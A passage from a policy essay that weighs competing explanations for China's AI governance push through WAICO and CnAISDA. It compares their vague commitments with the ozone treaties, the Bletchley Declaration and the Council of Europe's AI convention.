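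The evidence that the state is committed is weaker. Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to have a place in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority is economic growth. The state may be giving worried scientists a platform without accepting the limits they want.

### Norms and institutions

Arindrajit Basu (2026), a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing is moving from exporting equipment to rewriting the rules, norms and institutions of AI governance. He cites the 2024 resolution, which connects AI with development and national sovereignty, and the Group of Friends that China chairs with Zambia, an eighty-member group that includes UN bodies. He expects China to build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN.

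Basu also attributes the timing to the room China gained when the United States cut its cyber diplomacy and left two international bodies on digital rights and skills at the start of 2026. This fits a puzzling feature of the table, because a government that wants to shape norms can benefit even from a document that obliges nobody to do anything.

Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. WAICO's 38 signatories have weakened that claim, but signing required little of them. Basu also doubts that developing countries will fully adopt China's state-centred approach, since many also value human-rights safeguards.

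### A route to markets

Schaefer regards WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over governance and to push developing countries towards Chinese AI technology. She thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on it. She wanted a broader range of members before calling the effort a success, but later signatories such as Togo, Iran and Vietnam have not broadened it much.

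Wong and Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, explain how rules and sales could support each other. A country that buys Chinese data-centre equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese regulations for convenience. Chinese products would already comply with those regulations, while American companies would have to build a special version, accept censorship or leave. Their best evidence is that Chinese companies have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017, an average of about $200 million per country. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia.

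These figures are better evidence of opportunity than of motive. Wong and Fedasiuk are also trying to persuade Washington to compete, and much of the harm they describe to American companies is a forecast. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing for CEIAS, points out that when anyone can download a model, its developer can't charge much for it, so China could win users all over the world and still make little money from models. Any profits from this strategy will probably have to come from cloud services, equipment or applications.

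### A container for existing projects

Blablová describes WAICO as "an institutionalized container" for AI work that China already does with individual countries, mostly in the Global South, and thinks its vagueness fits China's recent habit of announcing initiatives. On this view, the gap between grand language and modest duties exists because officials have gathered existing programmes under a new name, not because they have a hidden plan.

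The 2026 pledges support her argument. China was already training foreign officials and had installed its weather-warning system in several countries before Xi promised more of both. He also promised an AI centre with BRICS, which may be a new centre or a larger role for the China-BRICS AI centre that Basu describes as having opened in Shanghai in 2025. Even so, 5,000 training places would be an expansion, so the container does more than relabel existing work.

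### What would tell them apart

All four explanations may be partly true, since scientists, diplomats and companies in China want different things. The container explanation fits WAICO best so far, if only because the organisation has not yet done anything new. The next few years should provide better evidence:

- If Beijing held back a profitable Chinese model, at home as well as abroad, because it had failed a test for catastrophic risk, sincere concern would become much more plausible. An export ban alone could also serve to keep valuable technology in China.
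- Basu's account predicts that WAICO members will agree on wording before UN meetings and then defend it together. The UN Dialogue in May 2027 may be the first opportunity to see this.
- WAICO's platform for matching buyers and suppliers will test the market explanation. If American and European companies can use it on equal terms, that explanation loses much of its force. If training courses use only Chinese tools, it gains some.
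- Blablová's explanation predicts a first annual report full of projects that began before WAICO did, with little new money. A large independent budget would count against it.

More speeches about loss of control would help very little, because each explanation gives Chinese leaders some reason to make them.

### Vague language as a first step

A defender of the Chinese documents could reply that agreements often have to start out vague. As with framework treaties, governments that would refuse a strict rule may accept a shared general statement, get used to meeting, and add duties as they learn more about the danger.

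The ozone treaties are the best historical case for this defence. Under the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and take appropriate measures to protect the ozone layer, but the convention set no limit on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s and to report their figures every year. In 1990, governments added a fund to help developing countries comply. The convention would have scored poorly on the seven questions, but within two and a half years it had led to a protocol that would have scored well on nearly all of them.

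The Vienna negotiators included a procedure for adding protocols to the convention, and the conference asked the UN's environment programme to arrange talks on a specific group of chemicals, with 1987 as the target. The countries that produced most of those chemicals were taking part. WAICO, by contrast, has no date for a safety rule, its treaty refers only to AI risks in general, and the United States has not signed it.

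It is too early to call WAICO a failure by the ozone standard, because two and a half years after the signing of its treaty will be January 2029. More than three years after Xi announced the 2023 initiative, the score for catastrophe prevention is still ½, while the score for development promises has risen from ½ to 4½. Chinese formulas can evidently lead to promises with numbers and deadlines, and so far they have done so for training courses and weather warnings.

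### The Bletchley Declaration

Western-led texts can be just as vague. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It states that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and are therefore "best addressed through international cooperation", which is close to the first steps of the shared-future argument. The declaration is more explicit about danger than China's initiative of the previous month, because it refers to catastrophic harm and to the special responsibility of frontier developers.

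It would score about 1 out of 7 as a set of promises to prevent catastrophe, with half a point for describing the work and half for scheduling a further meeting in 2024. It sets no budget or threshold, appoints nobody to check compliance, and requires almost nothing of its signatories, which include China. The best Chinese document in the table scores the same.

The difference lies more in what some signatories did at home. Britain and the United States set up institutes that test companies' models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. CnAISDA was not doing such testing when Singer and colleagues studied it. American policy has since shifted from safety towards opportunity, and the US institute's new name omits the word "safety".

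Making an agreement legally binding doesn't guarantee a firmer commitment either. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, opened a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024, but according to Magliveras, no state had ratified it by August 2026.
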